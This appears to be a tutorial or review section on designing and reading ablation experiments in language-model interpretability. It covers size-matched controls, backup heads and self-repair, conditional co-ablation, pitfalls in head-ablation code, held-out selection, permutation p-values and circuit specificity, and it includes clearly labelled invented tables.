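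If none of these works, the experimenter can still report the ablation, but has to leave open whether size explains the damage.

### When matching hides a real effect

Matching can also hide a unit's importance. Suppose a layer has a hundred small channels that do little and three large ones, and removing any one of the large ones ruins performance. Comparing one large channel with the other two would show no difference. That result is a reason not to call the tested channel unique, since it matters no more than others of its size, but the network still needs it.

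Matching on size is riskiest if channels become large because they are useful. Most language models train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight, so a channel can grow only while the rest of the training update enlarges its weights faster than decay shrinks them. If that enlarging effect is stronger for useful channels, they will tend to be large. Matching on size then compares useful channels with other useful channels and removes much of the effect that the score was meant to find. It removes even more if the network uses the size itself, as with confidence neurons.

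But size is not a reliable sign of usefulness either. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no top-three channels in common. Which channels become large seems to depend on chance early in training. The measured push also did not distinguish the large channels that survived from those that later collapsed.

Experimenters should therefore report comparisons with both random units from the same layer and magnitude-matched units. If ablating the top-scoring units does more damage than ablating random units, but no more than ablating magnitude-matched ones, the network may well need the top-scoring units, but the score is no better than magnitude for finding units it needs. If ablating them also does more damage than ablating magnitude-matched units, magnitude alone doesn't explain the result.

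## When removal does little harm: backups and compensation

Size-matched changes and matched comparison units guard against calling a unit essential when it isn't. But an ablation test can also make a unit look dispensable even though it contributes to the intact network's output, because other units may compensate for its loss.

### Two units that can each do the job

Suppose a network needs only one of two units, A and B. Removing either alone costs nothing, but removing both costs everything.

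The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, spreads the total loss over the units by averaging over every order in which an experimenter could remove them:

Shapley value of a unit = average over orders of (performance just before its removal − performance just after)

Removing A first doesn't change performance, and removing B next lowers it by 1. Reversing the order swaps these losses, so each unit has a Shapley value of 0.5. The table compares this network with two others, with full performance set to 1.

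| How the network uses A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value gives A and B credit even when ablating either one alone causes no loss, but it is the same for all three networks, so it can't show whether two units are substitutes or partners. The joint loss minus the sum of the single losses can show this, because it is +1 for the substitutes, 0 for the units that each supply half, and −1 for the partners.

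Shapley values also shrink as the number of substitutes grows. Eleven interchangeable units would each get 1/11 of the credit, and might rank below a minor unit that has no substitute. A whole network has too many possible removal orders to test them all, so methods such as Neuron Shapley, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* cites, estimate the average. On average, half of the other units are already missing when a given unit is removed, so many of the measurements come from networks too damaged to reveal much about the intact one.

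### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known case. It traces how GPT-2 small completes two-name sentences in which one person gives something to the other, the kind Li and Janson later used. Three attention heads near the end of the network, the *name movers*, attend to the recipient's name and raise its logit. The researchers measured performance by the *margin*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Ablating all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5 percent, although the researchers had expected it to collapse.

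After the ablation, other heads began to raise the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct effects and called them *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. An experimenter who studied only the intact model might not have grouped all eight together.

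Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had caused the redundancy. Dropout may have contributed in GPT-2, but it can't be the only cause, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it. Using 1,209 factual-recall prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by resampling and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

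### Repair and erasure

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show that an ablation can be harmless for two different reasons. Let a unit output x, which normally equals u, and let a later unit respond with f, so that the output is

y = x + f

In *erasure*, f = −x, so y is always 0. In *self-repair*, f is 0 while x has its normal value, u, and becomes u when x is removed, so y is always u. Ablating the first unit therefore leaves y unchanged in both cases, but the intact network used that unit's contribution only in self-repair, where it also had a replacement for it. In erasure, f always cancelled the contribution, so it never reached the output.

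When a later component partly erases an earlier one's output, removing the earlier one can appear to trigger repair. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the earlier component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though no other unit has taken over the removed component's function.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text as

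self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models had positive self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

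Part of the repair came from *erasure neurons* in the last MLP, which lower the correct token's logit and lower it less once the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect on over 40 percent of the tokens where that head mattered most. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so the largest change would be sizeable even if the changes were partly random, and Rushing and Nanda note that many smaller changes cancel out. The neurons involved also differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Experimenters therefore can't expect to find a fixed set of backup neurons for a head that they can ablate on every prompt.

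### Active compensation and passive rescaling

Both the Hydra effect and weaker erasure are active, in the sense that later units compute different outputs because their input has changed. Normalization, by contrast, can enlarge the remaining logits while every later unit outputs exactly what it did before. To separate these, an experimenter can record each later unit's direct effect before and after the ablation, using the divisor from the intact run for both. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair after ablating a group of heads into three parts:

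repair = R + B + N

R is the effect of heads that normally oppose the answer suppressing it less, B is the added contribution of the other remaining components, and N is the effect of the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which B accounted for 0.51, so active compensation made up more than half of the total even without counting R.

Some researchers question whether such responses should count as repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even without ablation. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tended to point away from the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore shrink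 the next layer's correction and reduce the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that researchers who look for compensation only after a deletion miss the opposition already present in the intact model.

Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the same three heads again, and its results suggest that opposition still plays a large part. The table gives the direct contributions to the margin, in logits.

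| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups tripled their contribution, but the other heads offset slightly more of the loss. Since the other heads' total contribution to the margin was negative before the ablation, some of their change must come from negative contributions shrinking. A change in the normalization divisor can't explain these shifts, because it multiplies every head's contribution by the same positive factor, so it could not triple one group's total while changing the sign of another's.

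### Removing the primary heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proposes a method for finding backups. The experimenter supplies a set S of *primary* units, such as the name movers, then ablates every other unit u twice, once with S in place and once with S removed. The score is the growth in the unit's effect:

growth(u) = E(effect of removing u after S) − E(effect of removing u alone)

Each effect is a vector v of changes in the logits, and E measures its size:

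E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average logit change, weighted by those probabilities. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero because it doesn't affect the probabilities. Changes to likely tokens count for more. The study averages E over prompts.

In the two-unit example, suppose A is the primary unit and B is its backup. Removing B has no effect while A is intact, but once A has been removed, removing B eliminates all of the network's performance. Removing an irrelevant unit has no effect in either case. A score computed for one unit at a time in the intact network cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant unit. The study proves this with a backup whose activation, gradient and single-ablation effect are identical to those of a unit that does nothing.

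The researchers zeroed heads in GPT-2 small on 96 prompts and ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers. They scored each ranking by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC for the 8 backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
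| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

The subtraction helps because some heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present. With mean ablation instead of zeroing, growth reached an AUC of 0.974. Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups ranked among the top eight heads, and about six ranked among the top 20.

The labels may also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their direct effects after ablating the name movers, and the method uses the same ablation. The study therefore built a second reference set of five heads from attention patterns, copying behaviour and small direct effects in the intact model. Growth reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, against 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five heads are among the original eight, so this check is only partly independent.

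Researchers can sometimes find likely backups without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, which makes co-activation a useful low-compute first screen. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that consider each unit separately.

### Matched wrong sets and frozen normalization

Removing any three heads disturbs the model, which might by itself increase other heads' effects. To test this, the researchers scored 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in the logits (measured by E), and average depth. They used each set as S on new prompts. These *geometry-matched* wrong sets recovered the backups with an average AUC of about 0.40 on both groups of test prompts, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the name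 movers.

This is strong evidence that the growth depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the output changes. But the sets matched only in how much their removal changed the output. Removing them may have changed the residual stream by a different amount, so this control does not test the same thing as a size-matched null.

Adding unrelated heads to the primary set makes recovery worse. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving primaries out did no such harm, since a single name mover still gave 0.94. An experimenter who is unsure about a head should probably omit it.

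Normalization produced about a fifth of the backups' measured growth, because removing the primaries changes the divisor for every later computation. When the researchers froze the divisor at every LayerNorm, the backups kept 81 percent of their average growth (0.062 instead of 0.076). The average for other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, so rescaling had also raised their scores and made the backups harder to pick out. Freezing the divisor therefore raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. When the researchers also froze the mean that LayerNorm subtracts, the AUC was 0.978.

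To test whether the selected heads cause the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact run, so those heads could not respond to the removal. Holding the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The reduction was 0.90 for the eight heads with the most growth and 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied considerably.

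### Why more damage is not a better result

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests proposed backups by removing the eight heads each method contributed, along with the name movers, and measuring how closely the result matches that of removing the name movers and the eight documented backups. Harm alone would not identify backups, because removing unrelated heads that the task depends on also does harm.

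| Heads removed with the name movers | Accuracy | Average difference in margin from the known knockout | KL divergence from the known knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 71.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Most growth | 77.9% | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Next eight by growth | 55.2% | 2.03 | 1.38 |
| Gradient-based score (AtP*) | 18.0% | 2.70 | 1.02 |
| Random | not given | 1.24 | 0.47 |

The gradient-based score would rank far ahead if judged only by damage, although none of its eight heads is a documented backup. The study also measured how much each knockout changed predictions on unrelated text. The KL divergence from the intact model was 0.47 for the gradient-based set, 0.14 for the heads with the most growth, and 0.09 for the documented backups, so removing the gradient-based set evidently damaged the model more generally.

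Reproducing a known knockout is the better criterion, but the margins in the table only weakly support the method. Removing the name movers alone lowers the margin by 0.28, and removing the backups too lowers it by 1.30. If both experiments used the same prompts, removing eight heads that did nothing in place of the backups would give margins that differ from the known knockout's by at least 1.02 on average, hardly more than the 0.99 for the heads with the most growth. The KL divergence is more convincing because it compares the probabilities of all tokens, although the comparison has no row for removing the name movers alone.

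The criterion also requires a documented set of backups, which the researchers had only for this task, so they returned to measuring damage when they tested eight other models on *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by growth. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four plus ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times the random figure, slightly below the 6.86 for heads chosen by the gradient-based score. These results show that growth finds heads that matter once the primaries are removed, but not that those heads are backups.

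A further test on GPT-2 small compared each head's growth with how much it compensated, measured by fixing the head's output at its value in the intact model. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. Growth is therefore reasonable for listing candidate heads, but it is a poor estimate of how much each one compensates.

### When and how to ablate groups

A group ablation is worth running when a unit has a large direct effect but removing it does little harm, or when several units appear to do the same thing. It is also the right test when the claim is about a function, such as copying names, rather than a particular unit. Self-repair is usually incomplete, so single ablation often still identifies the most important units. Rushing and Nanda expect errors mainly for borderline units, though on some narrow tasks the repair may be complete.

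The experimenter should choose the group before measuring its joint damage. There are about three trillion ways to choose eight heads from 141, and the most damaging choice would look impressive in almost any network. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when testing whether their circuit of 26 heads was complete. For a set K of heads, they compared the margin of the circuit without K with that of the whole model without K. Random sets and sets of heads with the same role revealed gaps in a deliberately simplified circuit, while the full circuit did well on these tests. But a greedy search for the worst K found differences of up to 3.09 logits for the full circuit, 87 percent of the model's normal margin, and similarly large differences for the simplified one. These sets mixed heads of several kinds and were hard to interpret.

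Better grounds for a group include:

- *A shared role.* In GPT-2 small, attention from the end of the sentence to the correct name identified the backups with an AUC of 0.96, without any ablation.
- *Co-activation* with the primary units in the intact model.
- *The architecture*, as when Kousar and Zia removed all of MambaVision's attention mixers together.
- *Growth after removing the primaries*, measured on separate prompts.

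Growth is the least independent of these because it is calculated from ablations. A head with a high growth score must have a substantial effect once the primaries are removed, so finding that effect again on new prompts confirms the measurement but adds little evidence about the head's role.

The group then needs the same controls as a single unit, including random groups matched for number, layer and activation size. Reporting the joint loss beside the sum of the single losses also helps. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers and eight backups one at a time gives losses that add up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together reduces the margin by 1.30. For random groups of eleven heads, the joint loss roughly equaled the sum of the single losses, so the excess is not a general result of removing that many heads. Even the joint loss is only about half of the intact margin, so the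 model also relies on other components.

### Retraining after removal

All of these experiments leave the weights unchanged, so any compensation happens within a single run. If the experimenter trains the network further after removing a unit, the other units can learn to replace it. Recovery then shows that the remaining network can learn the task without the unit, which matters for pruning, but not that the original network could perform the task without it. Failure to recover may only mean that the training was too short.

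Retraining can also change parts of the network that the experimenter didn't alter. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) describes resetting and retraining chosen heads in BLOOM, a family of language models. Attention shifted across the whole network, in ways that depended on the training text. In one experiment, resetting and retraining 14 mostly healthy heads produced a model that for a time had 25 percent better perplexity on the training text than the original. A fair test therefore requires giving the same extra training to the intact network and to a network that has lost a matched random unit. If all three networks end at the same performance, the removed unit was replaceable, however much damage its removal caused before retraining.

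## Measuring the damage and reading the conditions together

An ablation test with controls produces one number for each condition. Before comparing these numbers, an experimenter has to confirm that the code removed the intended unit, that the measure of damage could detect a loss, and that the tested units didn't reach the top of the ranking by chance. Huang checked all three for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using two simple tasks with 200 examples each. In the copying task, the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it should add two numbers between 1 and 20.

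### Checking what the code removed

GPT-2's attention module joins the outputs of a layer's twelve heads into one long vector, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each entry of the result can contain something from every head, so ablating one head requires zeroing its part of the vector before the multiplication. Zeroing the same positions afterwards deletes part of all twelve heads' combined output and leaves most of the chosen head's contribution in place.

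Suppose two heads output one number each, 2 and 5, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, (7, −3). Removing the first head gives (5, −5), and removing the second gives (2, 2). Zeroing the first entry of (7, −3) gives (0, −3), which matches neither.

Huang found this mistake in existing code and ran both versions. Across the 144 heads, the damage from the faulty ablation correlated at only 0.057 with the damage from the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

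The faulty code runs without errors and produces a plausible ranking, so an experimenter has to test for the mistake directly. Huang's tests check that the ablation zeroes one head's part of the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, and that the model's original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

### Accuracy and log-probability

GPT-2 small got 0 percent of the arithmetic questions and 99.5 percent of the copying examples right. No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero. When accuracy is near 100 percent, an ablation can greatly lower the probability the model gives the right word without changing its top prediction, so accuracy stays the same.

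The 95 percent interval for arithmetic accuracy runs from 0 to 0, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Huang calculated the interval by resampling the 200 examples, and because the model got all of them wrong, every resample also has an accuracy of 0. A model with a true accuracy of 1.5 percent would still get all 200 wrong about 5 percent of the time.

*Log-probability* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, measured in *nats*. It can change in both tasks. It averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.0006. Losing 0.4 nats multiplies a probability by 0.67, so it would lower 0.44 to about 0.29, and the correct answer may still be the most probable word.

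Log-probability has no lower limit, so a single example can dominate the average. If one answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.00005, that example loses 9.2 nats and outweighs more than twenty examples that lose 0.4 nats each. Log-probability can also fall while every answer stays correct. An experimenter who wants to claim that a model can't do a task without certain heads therefore needs to measure accuracy as well, on a task where the intact model scores well above chance.

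### Selecting on one half of the data, testing on the other

Choosing the top units and measuring their effect on the same examples exaggerates the effect. Suppose that none of 144 heads matters and that noise alone gives their measured effects a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five largest measured effects would still average about 0.11 nats, but the same five heads would average close to zero on new examples.

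*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns that using one dataset both to select and to test, which neuroscientists call double dipping, distorts the results. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a simulation in which a region's true responses to two conditions are the same. When the researchers define the region using the same data they test, the difference between the conditions looks significant (p < 0.01). The difference disappears when they define the region using independent data.

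Huang selected five heads using half of the copying examples and measured them on the other half. Ablating them one at a time lowered log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, with a 95 percent interval from 0.353 to 0.474. The table compares this drop with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers.

| Heads | Average loss (nats) | Middle 90 percent of sets |
|---|---|---|
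| Five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 comparison sets did as much damage as the selected heads. The 144 heads ranked in nearly the same order in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so measurement error had little effect on the selection.

This is good evidence that the effect is real and repeatable, but it doesn't test an importance score, because Huang ranked the heads by the damage from ablating them. The figure of 0.412 is an average of five separate ablations, so it doesn't show what the model would lose if all five heads were ablated together. The comparison sets also didn't match the selected heads in output size.

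Separate test data give an unbiased test only of choices the experimenter made before seeing the test results. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used three sets of questions: one for developing each method, one for fixing choices such as the layer, and one for a single final test. If a method fails the final test and the experimenter tries another on the same questions, those questions are being used for selection again, and with enough attempts one method will succeed by chance.

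### The Monte Carlo p-value

To express how unusual the tested set is, an experimenter counts how many of B random sets do at least as much damage. If that number is k, the *Monte Carlo p-value* is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the tested set were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to have any rank when all B + 1 sets are ordered by damage. Its chance of being among the top k + 1 would therefore be (k + 1)/(B + 1).

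Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the simpler fraction k/B is too small. With 20 random sets and a threshold of 0.05, k/B gives a significant result whenever k is 0 or 1. By chance alone, this happens 2 times in 21 (9.5 percent), almost twice the intended rate.

The formula (k + 1)/(B + 1) is exact when the random draws all differ from one another and from the tested set, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains. If repeats can occur, the p-value is slightly too large, which makes the test slightly conservative.

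In Huang's comparisons, k was 0 and B was 1,000, so p was 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This is the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws, however extreme the result. If an experimenter can find only nine matched sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so the comparison can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the tested units do more damage than all nine.

### Testing many units

Huang tested one set of heads, fixed in advance on other data. Testing all 144 heads separately at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about seven significant results even if no head mattered. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or 0.00035. To reach a p-value that low, each head needs at least 2,879 random comparisons. If every comparison is a new size-matched null, testing all 144 heads takes over 400,000 runs of the whole test.

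Using k/B is especially harmful here because it can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant under any correction. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random comparisons each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

When a ranking contains thousands of units, researchers often limit the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of false results among the units they report. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of features that have similar correlations with one another but no link of their own to the label. With a limit of 10 percent, it reports 129 features and describes at most 10 percent of them as false, but the limit holds only on average over repeated experiments, so any single list may contain more. The method tests only whether a feature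 is associated with the label, not whether removing it does harm.

Correcting for many tests doesn't remove every false result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper analysed a language model with random weights and found activations that seemed to correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. A correction would remove these weak correlations, but a probe trained on the random model also predicted sentiment better than chance, presumably because random weights preserve some information about the words. A score that finds equally impressive units in an untrained copy of the network is therefore weak evidence of what training produced.

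### Is the damage specific to the task?

To test whether the five heads matter especially for copying, Huang subtracted the drop in log-probability on arithmetic from the drop on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so ablating the heads must have lowered log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as on copying. The differences for random sets of heads averaged 0.011 nats but varied widely, and about 77 of the 1,000 were at least as large as 0.139 (p = 0.078). In a single larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to report whatever the result, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

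In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). A significant result in DistilGPT2 and a non-significant one in GPT-2 don't establish that the top heads are more specific in DistilGPT2. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, show that two nearly identical effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, and recommend testing the difference between them directly.

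Arithmetic is also a poor comparison task for these models, because they can't do it. An ablation that only makes a model less certain lowers the probability of likely words and raises the probability of unlikely ones. It would reduce the log-probability of the correct answer on copying and could increase it on arithmetic, so general damage might look specific to copying. A task that the intact model performs about as well as copying would be a fairer comparison.

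Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed different sets of units and measured every loss on the same task, which avoided comparing losses on different tasks. They tested five language models on six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 training examples, they scored all units with one of two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10 percent. A task's *circuit* contained the units that were in the top 10 percent for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

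Their measure of necessity compares the circuit with a random set of the same number and kinds of units:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

The *specificity gap* is the accuracy lost on a task when the researchers ablate that task's circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. They also measured *reuse*, the share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit.

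| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

For heads and whole MLPs, mostly the same units recurred across examples, but ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task little more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, although few neurons recurred across examples. Mean ablation gave the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLPs, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

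The low specificity of the larger units may be partly due to circuit size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 24 of the model's 26 MLPs, so any other circuit of 24 MLPs would share at least 22 of them. Removing that many may also ruin performance so completely that comparing accuracy wouldn't reveal which circuit does more harm. With only the top 1 percent of units, the addition circuit was specific in most models. The gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits also narrowed, from 29.4 to 18.1 points, when the share of selected units rose from 10 to 30 percent.

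Circuit size affects the random control too. The addition circuit contains 24 MLPs, leaving only two outside it, so no random set from the rest of the model can match both the number and type of its components. Necessity is hard to interpret for that model because a weaker control would inflate it.

Low necessity can also be misleading. It was low for the logic task, but Gemma 2 2B Instruct answered only 57 percent of those questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Accuracy had so little room to fall that we can't tell from this result whether the circuit supports the model's ability to do the task.

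### When a difference isn't significant

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two conditions do equal damage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, note that such a result often fits both no effect and a large one, and recommend looking at the confidence interval. If the tested units do 3 points more damage than their controls, with an interval from −4 to 10, the data fit both equal damage and a 10-point difference. To claim that the damage is practically equal, an experimenter needs an equivalence test like Kousar and Zia's. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* estimates that about 81 percent of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have mistaken it for no effect.

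Even a measured difference of zero may mean little. Eftekharizadeh notes that a model that always writes its most likely next word produces the same text unless an intervention changes which word that is. The probabilities may therefore change a good deal with no measured effect on the text. Accuracy can likewise stay the same while the probabilities change. When intervening on the tested units has no more effect than a control, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion that the effect is "not established", since another measure or intervention might still reveal one.

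### Reading an invented table

The results below are invented. A language model answers 80 percent of 1,000 test questions correctly. An experimenter has used other questions to rank the channels of one layer and now tests the top 20. The values for the null, the magnitude-matched channels and the random channels are averages over many draws.

| Condition (invented data) | Accuracy lost (points) | Top 20 minus this condition |
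|---|---|---|
| Top 20 channels zeroed | 30 | |
| Top 20 zeroed, survivors rescaled | 26 | 4 |
| Size-matched null | 21 | 9 |
| Magnitude-matched channels zeroed | 22 | 8 |
| Random channels zeroed | 2 | 28 |
| Lowest-scoring channels zeroed | 0.1 | 29.9 |

Zeroing the top channels does only 8 or 9 points more damage than the controls that match the size of the change. A scrambled change of the same size does 21 points of damage, and zeroing other channels of similar magnitude does 22. If the last two rows were the only controls, the top channels would look essential, because zeroing them does 15 times as much damage as zeroing random channels (a difference of 28 points) and 300 times as much as zeroing the lowest-scoring ones.

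Eftekharizadeh found a similar drop in a real experiment. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, then explained their answers. In one model, altering activations along a direction that encoded the expert's choice affected the explanation significantly more than altering them along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction built by the same procedure from scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so a comparison with the random direction alone would have made the result look much stronger.

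The top 20 channels are also missing in the rescaled row. Restoring the state norm there recovered 4 points, so the shortened activation vector probably caused some of the damage. It may have caused more than 4 points, because enlarging the remaining channels can itself do harm.

The controls overlap, so these rows can't be read as separate shares of the damage. Zeroing magnitude-matched channels also makes a large change and may also shorten the vector. Attributing 4 points to the norm, 21 to the size of the change and 22 to large activations would account for 47 points, but the total loss was only 30.

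Damage from different sources also doesn't simply add up. Suppose a disturbance of this size causes a 21-point drop by itself, losing the channels' content would cause a 15-point drop by itself, and both together cause a 30-point drop. Losing the content then accounts for 9 points of damage if the disturbance is counted first, but 15 if the content is counted first. No experiment can measure the 15 directly, because removing a channel's content always changes the activation vector. The content effect is the 9 points that losing the content adds to the damage from the disturbance, so it doesn't measure the content's total importance.

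The experimenter also has to check whether a difference of 8 or 9 points could be due to chance. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a 95 percent interval for the excess over the null of roughly 5 to 13 points with 1,000 questions, or about −1 to 19 with 200. Comparing the conditions question by question usually narrows the interval, while accounting for variation between draws of the null widens it.

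The spread among the magnitude-matched sets also matters. If their damage follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, fewer than 1 percent of them would do 30 points of damage or more. If the standard deviation is 6 points, about 9 percent would, and the top 20 would be a fairly ordinary set of large channels.

With the smaller spread, the experimenter could write: *Zeroing the top 20 channels does much more damage than zeroing random ones. Most of the extra damage also appears after changes of similar size or after zeroing other channels of similar size, but zeroing the top 20 does 8 to 9 points more.* With the larger spread, the experimenter would have to replace the last clause with a statement that the results don't establish that zeroing the top 20 does more damage than zeroing other large channels.

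### Two other outcomes

In the next table, also invented, zeroing the top 20 channels again causes a 30-point drop, but the controls lead to very different conclusions.

| Condition (invented data) | Survives every control | Survives none |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 channels zeroed | 30 | 30 |
| Top 20 zeroed, survivors rescaled | 29 | 7 |
| Size-matched null | 3 | 31 |
| Magnitude-matched channels zeroed | 4 | 29 |
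| Random channels zeroed | 2 | 30 |
| Lowest-scoring channels zeroed | 0.1 | 28 |

In the first case, restoring the norm hardly helps, and neither a scrambled change nor the loss of other large channels does much harm. The experimenter could conclude that the trained network needs these 20 channels on this task, and that neither the size of the change nor the size of their activations explains the damage. A claim about the information in these channels would also require damage under mean ablation, and a claim that they are specific to the task would require tests on other tasks.

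In the second case, removing any 20 channels does about the same damage, even the 20 with the lowest scores. Restoring the norm removes most of the damage, so the shortened vector is the likely cause. But a null can do 31 points of damage without shortening the vector, so the network is probably fragile to other large changes at this point too. The experimenter could write: *Zeroing any 20 channels in this layer lowers performance by about 30 points, and there is no evidence that the score identifies the channels that matter most.* The result would not justify calling the top 20 dispensable, because performance still fell by 30 points without them.
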